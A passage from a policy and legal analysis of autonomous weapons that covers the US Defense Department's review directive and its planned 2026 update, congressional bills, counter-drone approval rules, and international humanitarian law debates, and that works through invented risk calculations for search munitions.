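| Time and area | The weapon's design keeps it within the intended limits, or makes it stop or ask | No separate check |
| Risks to non-targets | The design and planned use account for them | No separate check |
| Testing | Plans exist | Testers have assessed performance in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
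| Later changes in conditions | No separate check | Somebody is monitoring for them |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

Oddly, the checks on area limits and on risks to non-targets appear only at the earlier stage, when officials have a design and few test results. The general testing rule still covers time and area, and the tests that officials examine before fielding must reflect the possible consequences of an unintended attack. But an explicit check before fielding would still be useful, because officials would then have real error rates to examine.

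An approval no longer covers a modified weapon if its algorithms, missions, intended environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those that officials approved. The experiments with recognition software suggest that this is the right list, but the Department did not define "substantially". Because the rule refers to modified versions and variants, it is also unclear whether an unmodified munition approved for the desert needs a new review before a force takes it to farmland, although the combatant commander's duty would still apply.

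Four groups of weapons are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- defences that an operator supervises and that protect bases or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles from sudden or massed attacks, if they engage equipment and not people;
- similar defences for uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, to equipment.

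They still need testing, training and a legal review. A Patriot battery guarding an air base in automatic mode would probably fall under the exemption for defences, since an operator can stop it and the missiles it targets count as equipment. The exemption makes sense for weapons that have to react in seconds, many of which were in service long before 2012. But it relies on operator supervision, which did not prevent the loss of the two aircraft in 2003.

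Whether LOCAAS needs the senior review depends largely on whether its intended use counts as "semi-autonomous". A munition that finds its target after launch can still qualify if an operator has selected a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, and the unit's tactics make it likely that the seeker will detect nothing else. A model of tank is not a specific target group. So a LOCAAS fired at a tank company that a drone had just detected in an orchard might not need the senior review, but one searching a district for any tank of that model would. If a service bought LOCAAS for the first use, a commander would need specific approval before using it for the second.

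The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the separate duties to have lawyers review the weapon and to test it before fielding it. The Institute for Law & AI lists a policy on autonomous weapons waivers among the notable AI provisions of Congress's defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026.

Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the 2023 revision of the Directive had turned a vague review into a procedure officials could follow, with a flowchart and a working group to advise weapon programmes, but had added no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) also found little radical change from 2012, and considered the Directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons.

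### What an approval file would give a weaponeer

Suppose the Army has a tube-launched munition that uses a camera to search for air-defence radar trucks, and it has passed both stages of review. The file below is invented, but each entry covers something the Directive requires officials to consider.

| Subject | What the file gives | What the weaponeer must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Target profile | Three models of radar truck | Whether the enemy has painted, covered or copied them |
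| Terrain | Steppe and open farmland | Whether this district, with its orchards, is similar enough |
| Light and weather | Daylight, visibility above 3 km | The forecast for the hours of the flight |
| Civilian traffic | About one vehicle per km² in the tests | How many vehicles are there today |
| Wrong attacks | One per 1,000 civilian vehicles met | Whether that rate applies here |
| Limits | At most 20 km² and 30 minutes; the munition disarms if it loses its position | How large the box should be, and where |
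| Procedures | Trained crew; two people check the boundaries; approved software version | Whether this unit meets the requirements |
| Quantity | Performance against each model of truck | How many to launch, or whether to use something else |

The analysts believe a radar truck is hiding somewhere in 20 square kilometres of farmland. It is harvest time, and drone pictures show about four civilian vehicles per square kilometre, or about 80 in all. At the density in the tests, a munition that searched the whole area would meet 20 vehicles, and the chance of at least one wrong attack would be 1 − 0.999²⁰, or 2 per cent, if its errors were independent. With 80 vehicles, the chance is 1 − 0.999⁸⁰, or 7.7 per cent, assuming the error rate stays the same among closely spaced lorries, which nobody has tested.

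The weaponeer could cut the box to 5 square kilometres, which would bring the figure back to 2 per cent. This would work well only if the analysts knew which quarter of the area held the truck. Waiting until night would clear the roads, but the testers worked in daylight, so a night attack would fall outside the approved conditions. A guided bomb might be better if a drone could find the truck and keep watching it.

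The file is most useful for ruling out options such as the night search. It does not show whether a 7.7 per cent risk is acceptable for this radar. The lawyers who reviewed the munition decided whether it could ever be used lawfully, but they did not decide whether this attack would be lawful.

This assumes the weaponeer has the file. The Directive requires training and procedures that explain the weapon's limitations, but it does not require anyone to give planners the test conditions or error rates. In the Patriot case, testers knew about the classification errors but the crews did not. A weaponeer who learned only that the munition was "approved" might consider the night search the obvious choice.

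### A new version, due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Department to update the Directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a wider instruction to speed up the use of AI in national security.

Support for an update also came from Congress and the Pentagon. At a Senate hearing in May, according to Military Times' *Pentagon policy isn’t keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026), the Republican senator Joni Ernst said that the Pentagon was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the Directive was not designed for. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, agreed that the policy needed updating, citing the weapons' growing capabilities, the threat from adversaries and lessons from the fighting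 with Iran. He expected the rules to change more often than in the past.

NSPM-11 contains instructions that could be hard to reconcile in the new text. Agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but they must also test AI systems rigorously and ensure they are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The definition of robustness includes maintaining performance even "outside intended operating conditions", a demanding standard that none of the recognition software in the experiments described earlier came close to meeting when the place or the light changed. Controllability means the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Read literally, this definition would rule out a munition with no radio link, unless the Department counts limits set before launch as control.

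The memorandum also gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. These methods could help weaponeers a good deal if they led different programmes to report error rates and test conditions in the same form.

Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, sent Hegseth a letter on 12 June with six questions about the rewrite. He asked how the new text would prevent attacks on US troops, what protected civilians in countries that host US forces, and whether the group developing autonomous weapons had staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm. He also asked whether the Pentagon had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in their territory, and how it was balancing rapid adoption against the risk of enemy manipulation.

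Gallego's less familiar concern is that an adversary might deliberately cause an accident. If the enemy could trick a US weapon into attacking civilians in a host country, that country's government might close its bases or airspace to US forces. Gallego cites no case of this, but an enemy would have reason to use decoys this way. Tests for ordinary errors might miss the software's weakness, because the enemy would search for the particular object or place that fools the software.

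The new Directive was due on 3 September 2026. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so people outside the government cannot tell what it would change. The Department may have finished a text without releasing it. Until it releases one, the 2023 version remains the best guide to what officials must check.

Outside proposals focus on what counts as a weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions over replacing them. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, goes further and would treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

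This would close a gap in the 2023 definitions, which allow software to find, identify and rank targets without making a weapon autonomous, provided that an operator keeps control over the decision to select them. An officer could take five minutes to approve 50 targets that the software proposed. The munitions that attack them can still count as semi-autonomous and skip the senior review, because the officer formally selected each target, even though the software did most of the choosing.

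### Bills in Congress

Congress could put rules of this kind into law, and a defence secretary could not then rewrite them alone. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence authorisation bill, finished on 10 June. The draft would write the existing review process into law and require that people be able to supervise autonomous weapons, intervene and take manual control. It would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. At the same time, the committee urged the Pentagon to make the most of autonomous weapons.

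The draft's record-keeping provisions may be its most valuable parts for weaponeers. It would require weapons to keep data on how they selected targets, and would set up a central store of reports on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Planners have had to estimate a search munition's false target attack rate from tests. They could check those estimates against records from real missions, at least where somebody recovers the data or the munition transmits it before it explodes.

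The House committee's draft is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon, but it goes further in one respect by extending the Directive to mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Individual senators have also introduced bills, including Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, which would set design and safety requirements.

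None of this was law by mid-November. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that the two chambers still had to negotiate and pass a joint version of the defence bill, with little time left. The rules may have better prospects in the next Congress, since the Democrats won both chambers in November. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), Jack Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee. He co-wrote the bill on which the committee based its text about autonomous weapons.

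### The targeting doctrine revised in April

While an update to the Directive was pending, the US military changed its instructions for choosing targets. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a revised joint targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not published it.

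The doctrine's new chapter on the future of targeting contrasts current practice, in which a person initiates an action, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. Elsewhere, it has new material on reducing harm to civilians.

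The chapter describes what may happen and does not authorise any weapon, so its immediate effect is probably small. It still matters for the pre-mission assessment, because monitoring an action that software has begun is a different job from deciding to begin it. Operators had this monitoring job in Patriot's automatic mode, and its developers assumed, but never tested, that they could recognise a wrong choice in time. If the armed forces adopt this arrangement more widely, planners will need to show beforehand that operators can do so.

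A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the Department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the revision resulted from a several-year process that drew on exercises, wargames and forecasts.

### Counter-drone weapons and borrowed approvals

Hegseth's memorandum of 28 September changed the approval process for weapons that stop drones. It covers jammers and other equipment as well as weapons that shoot, and many of these would be exempt from the Directive's senior review anyway. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports that officials must now treat delay in handling a request as an operational risk.

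The Department's press release, carried in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, lists the main changes. Officials must use relevant earlier approvals and test data to speed up similar decisions. They must also use interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests indicate a low or manageable risk. A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need.

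Much of this is sensible. If the Navy has already shown that a launcher doesn't explode when dropped, the Army gains little by repeating the test. Evidence about what a weapon will attack depends more on where it is used. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes the reuse of approvals for commanders who face "the same threat", but the same small drone may threaten a desert test range and a base beside a busy civilian airport. A system that mistook a light aircraft for a drone once in 10,000 sightings might never do so at the range but do so every few months at the airport. It therefore matters whether officials would treat moving the system from one to the other as a "material change", a term the press release does not define.

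Interim approvals could be better for a weaponeer than ordinary ones. An official who approves a system for 60 days, in daylight and away from flight paths, has to write those limits down, and somebody has to look at the results when the approval expires. The danger is that officials will keep renewing the approval without new evidence, or that another unit will use it without its conditions.

The memorandum also changes officials' incentives. An official who refuses a request must explain why in writing, and the refusal goes to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work. If an official has not acted within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that under a version dated 5 November, officials record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction". The corrected version also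 drops a line about coordinating fielding reviews with the help of a particular deputy general counsel.

Officials should have to justify a refusal, since a base without defences is also in danger. But the reports describe no comparable duty to report an approval that turns out badly. An official with incomplete test results may therefore find it safer to approve than to ask for another month of trials. The Department says the memorandum does not change the rules for operating counter-drone systems or permit anyone to compromise public safety.

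### Project Agincourt

On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. The leaders of Project Agincourt, the team setting it up, aim to have the command begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to a 30 November memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command's mission is to build affordable uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers. It needs authority from Congress, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* casts doubt on whether this year's defence bill will provide it.

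The project decides which systems to expand based on how they perform in competitions, exercises and combat. This is clearly a better basis for buying weapons than a contractor's claims, and it gives firms a reason to keep improving their products. It could also bring evidence from realistic conditions into decisions much sooner than the usual purchasing process does.

The results will depend heavily on how the organisers measure performance. In the example from Kish and colleagues, a cap on wrong attacks also made the munition miss more real targets. On a range with only target vehicles, the uncapped munition would win because it would have nothing to attack by mistake. The organisers could correct for this by adding lorries and farm machines to the range and deducting points for each wrong attack. Otherwise a weapon could be ordered in larger numbers because of a threshold that makes it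 more dangerous among civilians.

An autonomous weapon that won one of the competitions would still need the Directive's senior review unless it was exempt or had a waiver. But officials would find it harder to refuse a popular weapon that the force was already preparing to buy in large numbers.

### Speed and testing

The strongest argument for speed is that troops face these weapons now. Military Times reports that Iran used drones against US forces in the Persian Gulf, and uncrewed aircraft have repeatedly flown over US bases without permission. In the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, Hegseth writes that adversaries together produce millions of uncrewed systems a year, while the United States has been slow to field them. Test results also lose value over time. If approval takes two years, the enemy may have changed its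 camouflage and jamming before the weapon reaches a unit.

This is good evidence that delay is harmful, but weaker evidence that the Directive causes it. The counter-drone memorandum identifies radio frequencies, permission to connect to military networks, safety reviews and legal reviews as the main obstacles, and Hegseth's production comparison does not show how many weapons the senior review has delayed, or for how long. A government could remove a lot of paperwork without reducing the testing of target recognition.

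Those who want fuller testing can point to the Patriot shootdowns and to evidence that the Pentagon struggles to follow its existing guidance. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons. But the Directive makes monitoring a condition of fielding, so before the senior review, officials would have to confirm that any autonomous weapon among these projects will be monitored.

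The same audit raises doubts about who would do the checking. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's office for responsible AI had filled three of its 10 posts by February, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan were incomplete in April. The Directive requires reviewers to check AI weapons against that plan. Liang adds that the Pentagon proposed cutting the testing office's budget by two-thirds after Hegseth had halved its staff.

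Some military leaders also see confidence in a weapon as a condition of using it. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, can imagine AI deciding what to hit, but he said people need confidence that it will "deliver violence only where we intend" (AP, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026). A commander without that confidence may not use a quickly approved weapon, much as the restrictions after the second shootdown in effect took Patriot out of the war.

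More testing would not have been enough in 2003, though, because the Army did not restrict Patriot in response to the test results it already had. An early approval that names the terrain, light and traffic in which a weapon has worked would help a weaponeer more than a long test programme whose results only the testers see.

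## NATO practice and the law of attack: whether choosing the weapon is enough

A force that has approved an autonomous weapon must still use it lawfully, and the law of armed conflict applies to each attack separately. Several lawyers argue that a commander can comply by choosing a suitable weapon, place and time, and then letting the weapon find its own target. The main objection is that circumstances may change after launch, when nobody is checking the target or able to stop the attack.

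### Reviewing a weapon and planning an attack

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, covers weapons and attacks in separate articles. Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances, a check known as a weapons review. Article 57 requires the people who plan or decide on a particular attack to take precautions to spare civilians.

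| | Weapons review (Article 36) | Precautions in attack (Article 57) |
|---|---|---|
| When | Before the state adopts the weapon | While people plan and carry out each attack |
| What people must settle | Whether the law would forbid using the weapon in some or all circumstances | Whether the target is military, how to keep civilian harm to a minimum, and whether the expected harm is excessive |
| What they know | The design, test results and intended use | The place, the hour, the traffic and the expected military advantage |
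| If something changes | Lawyers review a significantly modified weapon again | Someone must cancel or suspend the attack |

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, treats the review as a demanding test. According to its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a weapon must be capable of lawful use in all the normal or expected circumstances. The result therefore depends heavily on where and how a state says it expects to use the weapon. A search munition that confuses lorries with radar trucks could pass review for use in empty desert but fail for use over farmland.

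Article 57 requires planners to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, where "feasible" usually means practically possible in the circumstances at the time. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods to avoid, or at least minimise, civilian harm. In weaponeering, this means that if a guided bomb and a search munition would both disable a radar, planners have a legal reason to prefer the one expected to cause less civilian harm. They must not launch an attack if they expect excessive civilian harm, and they must warn civilians if circumstances permit. If it becomes apparent during the attack that the target is not military, or that the harm would be excessive, someone must cancel or suspend it.

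The ICRC thinks some autonomous weapons would fail the review whatever precautions a commander took. Its examples are weapons whose output users cannot understand, predict or explain, weapons that keep learning after activation, and complex swarms that behave as a group in ways nobody programmed. The argument is strong for software that keeps learning during a mission, because the software has changed since it was tested. It is weaker for a fixed neural network, because testers can measure how often it errs in given conditions. The ICRC wants a ban on weapons whose effects users cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. If "sufficiently" requires a full explanation of each decision, the ban would cover most current recognition software. If measured error rates are enough, many weapons could pass for use in the conditions in which they were tested.

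### Which states have these duties

More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, including 30 of NATO's 32 members. The exceptions are the United States and Turkey. Other important military powers that are not parties include Israel, India and Pakistan.

A state outside the treaty may still have similar duties under customary law, which arises from the general practice of states and binds nearly all of them. The ICRC regards the main precautions in Article 57 as customary. The United States accepts a duty to take feasible precautions but disagrees with the ICRC on some details. The customary status of Article 36 is less settled, though the Pentagon reviews its weapons under its own policy.

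At UN talks on autonomous weapons in September 2026, Turkey's delegate said that each state should conduct legal reviews under its own obligations, and that Turkey's acceptance of the draft wording did not mean the wording reflected settled customary law, according to a United Nations transcript. For a NATO planner, this means that an ally may have reviewed a munition it supplies under different legal standards, or under a policy that it could change. An ally that is party to the Protocol would have to do its own review before adopting the weapon.

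### Control through planning

Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, a chapter in a NATO book for defence policymakers, argues that critics expect too much of autonomous weapons, because no rule of the law of armed conflict requires a weapon to tell soldiers from civilians or to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. The law requires that the effects of people's decisions be lawful. A munition that cannot tell a tank from a bus might therefore be lawful to use where there are tanks and no buses. Roorda would drop the word "autonomous" because it encourages people to look to the weapon for legal judgement.

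Roorda gives the most weight to the last decision that can affect the violence. A sniper makes that decision by pulling the trigger. If a crew can reprogram a cruise missile in flight, they make it at their last opportunity to do so. For a platform that searches an area for tanks, the decision comes at launch, even if the first shot follows hours later.

The person making this decision should consider at least five things:

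- the situation now;
- how the weapon is likely to work, and with what effects;
- how the situation could change before those effects occur;
- how accurate the intelligence is;
- what the law and the commander's orders require.

Someone who is not convinced that the effects will be acceptable should cancel the launch, or postpone it and keep planning. Roorda suggests many ways to reduce the uncertainty, such as a smaller area, a shorter operation, more intelligence, a cordon or a different weapon. A planner could also limit the weapon to targets that don't resemble civilian objects in the same area. Roorda expects that, paradoxically, a commander may restrict a sophisticated weapon more than a simple one, because its responses may be harder to predict.

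Ekelhof places less weight on a single decision, because she sees people exercising control throughout the targeting cycle. Analysing an enemy's air defences can take months, and she estimates that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 per cent of the work of targeting. Staff may hand some of that work to software, and people who debate only the munition would overlook this. She thinks autonomous technology could increase human control by giving people a better picture of the battlefield, or reduce it if armed forces adopt the technology carelessly.

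Two Dutch government advisory bodies, one on international affairs and one on international law, made a related argument in *Autonomous Weapon Systems: The Need for Meaningful Human Control* (2015). They distinguished a narrow loop, in which a weapon selects and attacks a target, from a wider loop, in which people set objectives, choose the weapon and decide to deploy it. They argued that people could be absent from the narrow loop and still exercise control through the wider one. These Dutch arguments are not fully independent of one another, because Ekelhof commented on Roorda's chapter and Dutch ministries commissioned her research.

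The American law professor Eric Talbot Jensen reached a similar conclusion from the law alone in a 2020 article in *International Law Studies*, "The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error) in the Law of Armed Conflict". He argues that the law requires an analysis before an attack, but not human judgement at the moment of attack.

Ordinary artillery supports this view. Once a gun crew has fired, nobody can verify the target again or stop the shell, and that does not make artillery unlawful. But a shell lands within a minute or two at a place the crew chose, so the facts that justified firing it will usually still hold. A munition that searches for six hours depends on the facts holding for far longer and across a much larger area.

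NATO's procedure also supports Roorda less than the chapter's title suggests. Roorda distinguishes a particular enemy vehicle at a known location from a class of vehicles that commanders have approved for attack. When a force finds a member of the class, staff must collect more information about it before they can nominate it for attack, a step that a munition searching alone omits. Similarly, Ekelhof says that staff must keep updating the intelligence on a target because the target and its surroundings keep changing, but a weapon with no radio link has only the intelligence available at its launch.

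### Six hours over a valley

Suppose a commander launches a search munition at 6 a.m. over a valley five kilometres on a side. Its software recognises a radar truck by the box-shaped cabin and folded mast. The munition will attack one such truck, or disarm itself at noon if it has not attacked by then. Drone pictures from the previous evening show an empty road. At 9.20, a convoy of 40 civilian vehicles enters the valley, carrying families from a town under fire. Ten of them are lorries with box-shaped bodies.

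In invented figures, the munition mistakes a lorry of that kind for the radar truck 2 per cent of the time and any other civilian vehicle 0.1 per cent of the time. If it meets all 40 vehicles and its errors are independent, the chance that it attacks one of them is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰ × 0.999³⁰ ≈ 21 per cent

The evening's pictures do not show who will use the road the next morning, so what the planner could foresee depends on other information. If an aid agency had told the force about the convoy, or if families had left the town by this road every morning that week, the planner should have expected the convoy. If fighting broke out near the town only at 8 a.m., the planner may have had no reason to expect this convoy. But civilians often flee fighting along the nearest open road, so a planner could foresee a convoy like this one without knowing when it would come.

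Suppose convoys use the road at random times, on average once every two days. The chance that at least one arrives within *t* hours is then 1 − e^(−*t*/48). That is about 12 per cent for a six-hour flight and 4 per cent for a two-hour flight. Multiplying by the 21 per cent gives the risk, at launch, that the munition attacks a convoy:

| Plan | Risk of an attack on a convoy |
|---|---|
| Six hours, nobody can cancel | 2.4% |
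| Two hours, nobody can cancel | 0.8% |
| Six hours, and someone notices the convoy and stops the munition in time in four cases out of five | 0.5% |

A commander might reasonably accept 2.4 per cent if the radar was protecting an important missile battery. At 9.20 the risk rises to 21 per cent, and the commander would probably want to stop the search. In this example, a fairly reliable way to stop the munition reduces the risk more than cutting the flight to two hours, and it leaves more time to find the radar. The advantage disappears if the enemy jams the link or nobody is watching the road.

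NATO's 2008 doctrine, as Roorda quotes it, does not judge targeting decisions by hindsight, so the planner would not be at fault merely because a convoy came. But it also rules out negligence and wilful blindness as excuses, so a planner who never asked how often civilians used the road could hardly claim that the convoy was unexpected.

Article 57 requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to verify the target. Software may gather information for them, but it has no legal duties. At 6 a.m. the planners can verify that radar trucks of this model are military and that the target profile describes them well. They can also check how many similar vehicles are usually in the valley. They can't verify that the box-shaped vehicle the munition finds at 9.25 is a radar truck, because they don't yet know that the munition will find it.

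Jensen's position implies that the earlier check can be enough. That seems right where nothing else in the area resembles the target. It is doubtful over the valley, because the duty is to do everything feasible, and more may have been feasible. If the force had a spare drone that could have shown an operator each vehicle on the road before the munition attacked it, the commander would need a good reason for not using the drone.

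Article 57 covers the choice of weapon as well as the verification of the target, so a planner should compare weapons partly by what they allow people to check after launch. A commander who chose a munition with no radio link might answer that such a check was impossible. That answer is fair if only that munition could reach the valley, but much weaker if a munition with a link was available.

Cancelling requires knowledge of the convoy, the authority to stop the attack and a working link to the munition, and three different people could easily hold these. A liaison officer may hear of the convoy from an aid agency at 8.45, while a brigade headquarters has the authority and a launch crew 30 kilometres away has the controls. In the 2003 Patriot case, a battery with poor communications could not get information in time from the people who had it. A force could rehearse and time this chain before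 launch. If a message takes 50 minutes to reach the crew and a convoy crosses the valley in 20, the link offers little protection.

Lawyers also disagree about when such an attack begins. If it begins only when the munition picks out a lorry at 9.25, nobody assesses the attack. The ICRC therefore dates it from activation, when the weapon no longer needs a person to select and strike a target. It cites a similar rule in a landmine treaty, where several duties apply when soldiers lay a mine rather than when someone steps on it. If the attack begins at 6 a.m., the duty to cancel should apply for the whole flight, including after 9.20.

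The question matters more for a weapon that can strike several times. If the six hours were a single attack, a commander could weigh the expected harm to a convoy against the value of every radar the weapon might destroy. The ICRC treats each engagement as a separate attack, which would rule out that comparison.

### The Red Cross position

Like Roorda, the ICRC accepts that people can assess an attack only before activation, since by definition nobody intervenes afterwards. But it expects much more of the assessment. In its view, commanders must ensure that "any and all possible strikes" would be lawful, whatever triggers them, throughout the area and period in which the weapon is active.

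Taken literally, that standard would rule out the launch over the valley, because an attack on the convoy was possible. It would also rule out most other weapons, since a guided bomb can fail and fall on a house. The ICRC qualifies the standard by asking commanders to account for changes that are relevant and "reasonably foreseeable". This qualification makes the standard workable, but brings it closer to Roorda's third question, about how the situation could change.

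The larger disagreement is about who should set the limits. Roorda leaves them to the commander, who can choose planning measures to suit the case from a long list. The ICRC wants a treaty to make several of these measures compulsory. States would have to limit the types of target and the duration, scale and area of the operation, and use autonomous weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects were present. People would have to supervise the weapon effectively and be able to intervene and deactivate it. The ICRC would also ban weapons designed or used to attack people.

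The ICRC bases these rules partly on what armed forces already do. Most autonomous weapons in service either defend against missiles or attack radars and warships, and they are used where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many are fixed in place, and an operator supervises almost all of them in real time. Their record is therefore good evidence that planning works when combined with these restrictions, but weak evidence that it works without them. The ICRC worries that armed forces are now loosening the restrictions, for example by using loitering munitions offensively against more types of target.

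The ICRC distinguishes objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, from civilian objects that become military through their use, purpose or location. A radar truck remains a military object throughout a munition's six-hour flight, but a civilian bus that is a lawful target while it carries troops may go back to carrying schoolchildren before the munition reaches it. The bus looks the same in both cases, so a target profile based on its shape cannot detect the change.

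Limiting weapons to objects that are military by nature would solve the problem of the bus, but it would not protect the convoy, because the munition in the valley was already searching for a military radar and misidentified a lorry as one. The proposed limit on civilian presence would help more, because the commander would have to close the road first, choose another place, or use a weapon whose target a person had confirmed.

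Targeting people adds a further difficulty because their legal status can change in seconds. A soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight is no longer a lawful target. A planner can't predict at 6 a.m. which soldiers will have surrendered by 9.20. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) adds that weapons built to attack people could spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

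A defender of planning could reasonably object that the limit on civilian presence is too strict, because it would forbid the radar attack even if the only alternative was an artillery barrage that endangered more people. That would defeat the purpose of Article 57. But the objection depends on actually comparing the munition with the other weapons available, and a commander who has already decided to use it may not do so. For a search lasting hours, combining limits set beforehand with a means of stopping the weapon seems more defensible than relying on either alone. Blanchard and Bruun list both measures in their 2025 report for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI.

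### The drafts in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the treaty's group of government experts agreed in 2023 that states should limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration and scope of its operations. From 2024 the group worked on a "rolling text", a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round of talks.

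By early 2025 the draft mentioned limits on "types of targets, duration, geographical scope, and scale of the operation". The campaign group Article 36 (2025) called these core elements of meaningful control. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair also asked delegations whether people could in some cases exercise judgement and control indirectly, for instance before a system selects and engages a target.

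The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) allows for that. It calls for "context-appropriate" human judgement and control, but does not require a person to approve each target. Under the text, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements a weapon can undertake by itself. They should also keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and restrict it to military objects. The weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human involvement, including by learning during the mission.

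The draft sets no maximum time or area, and it introduces these measures with "should". A separate, stricter paragraph prohibits using a weapon if people can't anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires in the circumstances.

The launch over the valley could satisfy most of the listed measures, because the munition is limited to an area of 25 square kilometres, six hours, one type of target and one engagement. The measure on stopping the weapon would not necessarily help the convoy either. Under it, states should ensure that they can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself. A munition that disarms itself at noon meets the second option, but someone needs to stop it at 9.20 to protect the convoy.

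The limit on target types became weaker in 2026. The ICRC had read the December wording on military objects as restricting targets to objects that are military by nature. By August it was complaining that the chair's July draft had dropped this restriction, and it proposed restoring it, along with a ban on weapons triggered by people. It still considered the July draft a strong enough basis for negotiating a treaty. The draft required realistic testing in varied conditions and adequately predictable and reliable target selection.

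The experts' last meeting began on 31 August, and states made further cuts. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the chair's explanation for removing a paragraph that dealt with manufacturing, among other matters. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened obligations that states already had. The group adopted its report by consensus in a session that ran into the early hours of 5 September.

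According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final report says that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. Russia, the United States and other states had insisted on weakening other provisions. The report no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, design or development. For a weaponeer, predictability and reliability are probably the most serious losses, because the pre-mission assessment depends on both. Existing law still requires planners to limit an attack's effects, so they can't ignore predictability, but the deleted references would have given them firmer grounds for demanding test results.

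On the last day the chair also recorded that the group understood "specific group of targets" to mean targets that the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. The phrase does not cover a class of targets from which the system picks individual objects, and a weapon that works this way still fits the group's description of an autonomous weapon. The US Directive similarly distinguishes a specific formation from a model of tank. The munition over the valley would therefore count as autonomous, even though planners had chosen the model of truck, the area and the hours.

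Turkey stated that human control should not mean constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also understood the text to permit autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person had authorised beforehand, which is close to Roorda's position. Russia's delegate went further in the debate that followed, saying that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes and that there is no convincing case for new restrictions, according to the transcript for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria called the outcome well below its expectations and objected to fundamental changes that a few delegations had introduced at the last minute.

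### The November decision

Support for a treaty grew during these talks. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports that 42 states delivered a joint statement in September 2025 declaring the draft ready for negotiations. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 supporters of negotiations. Of these, 70 were parties to the convention, which was a majority of its members but not enough under the consensus rule.

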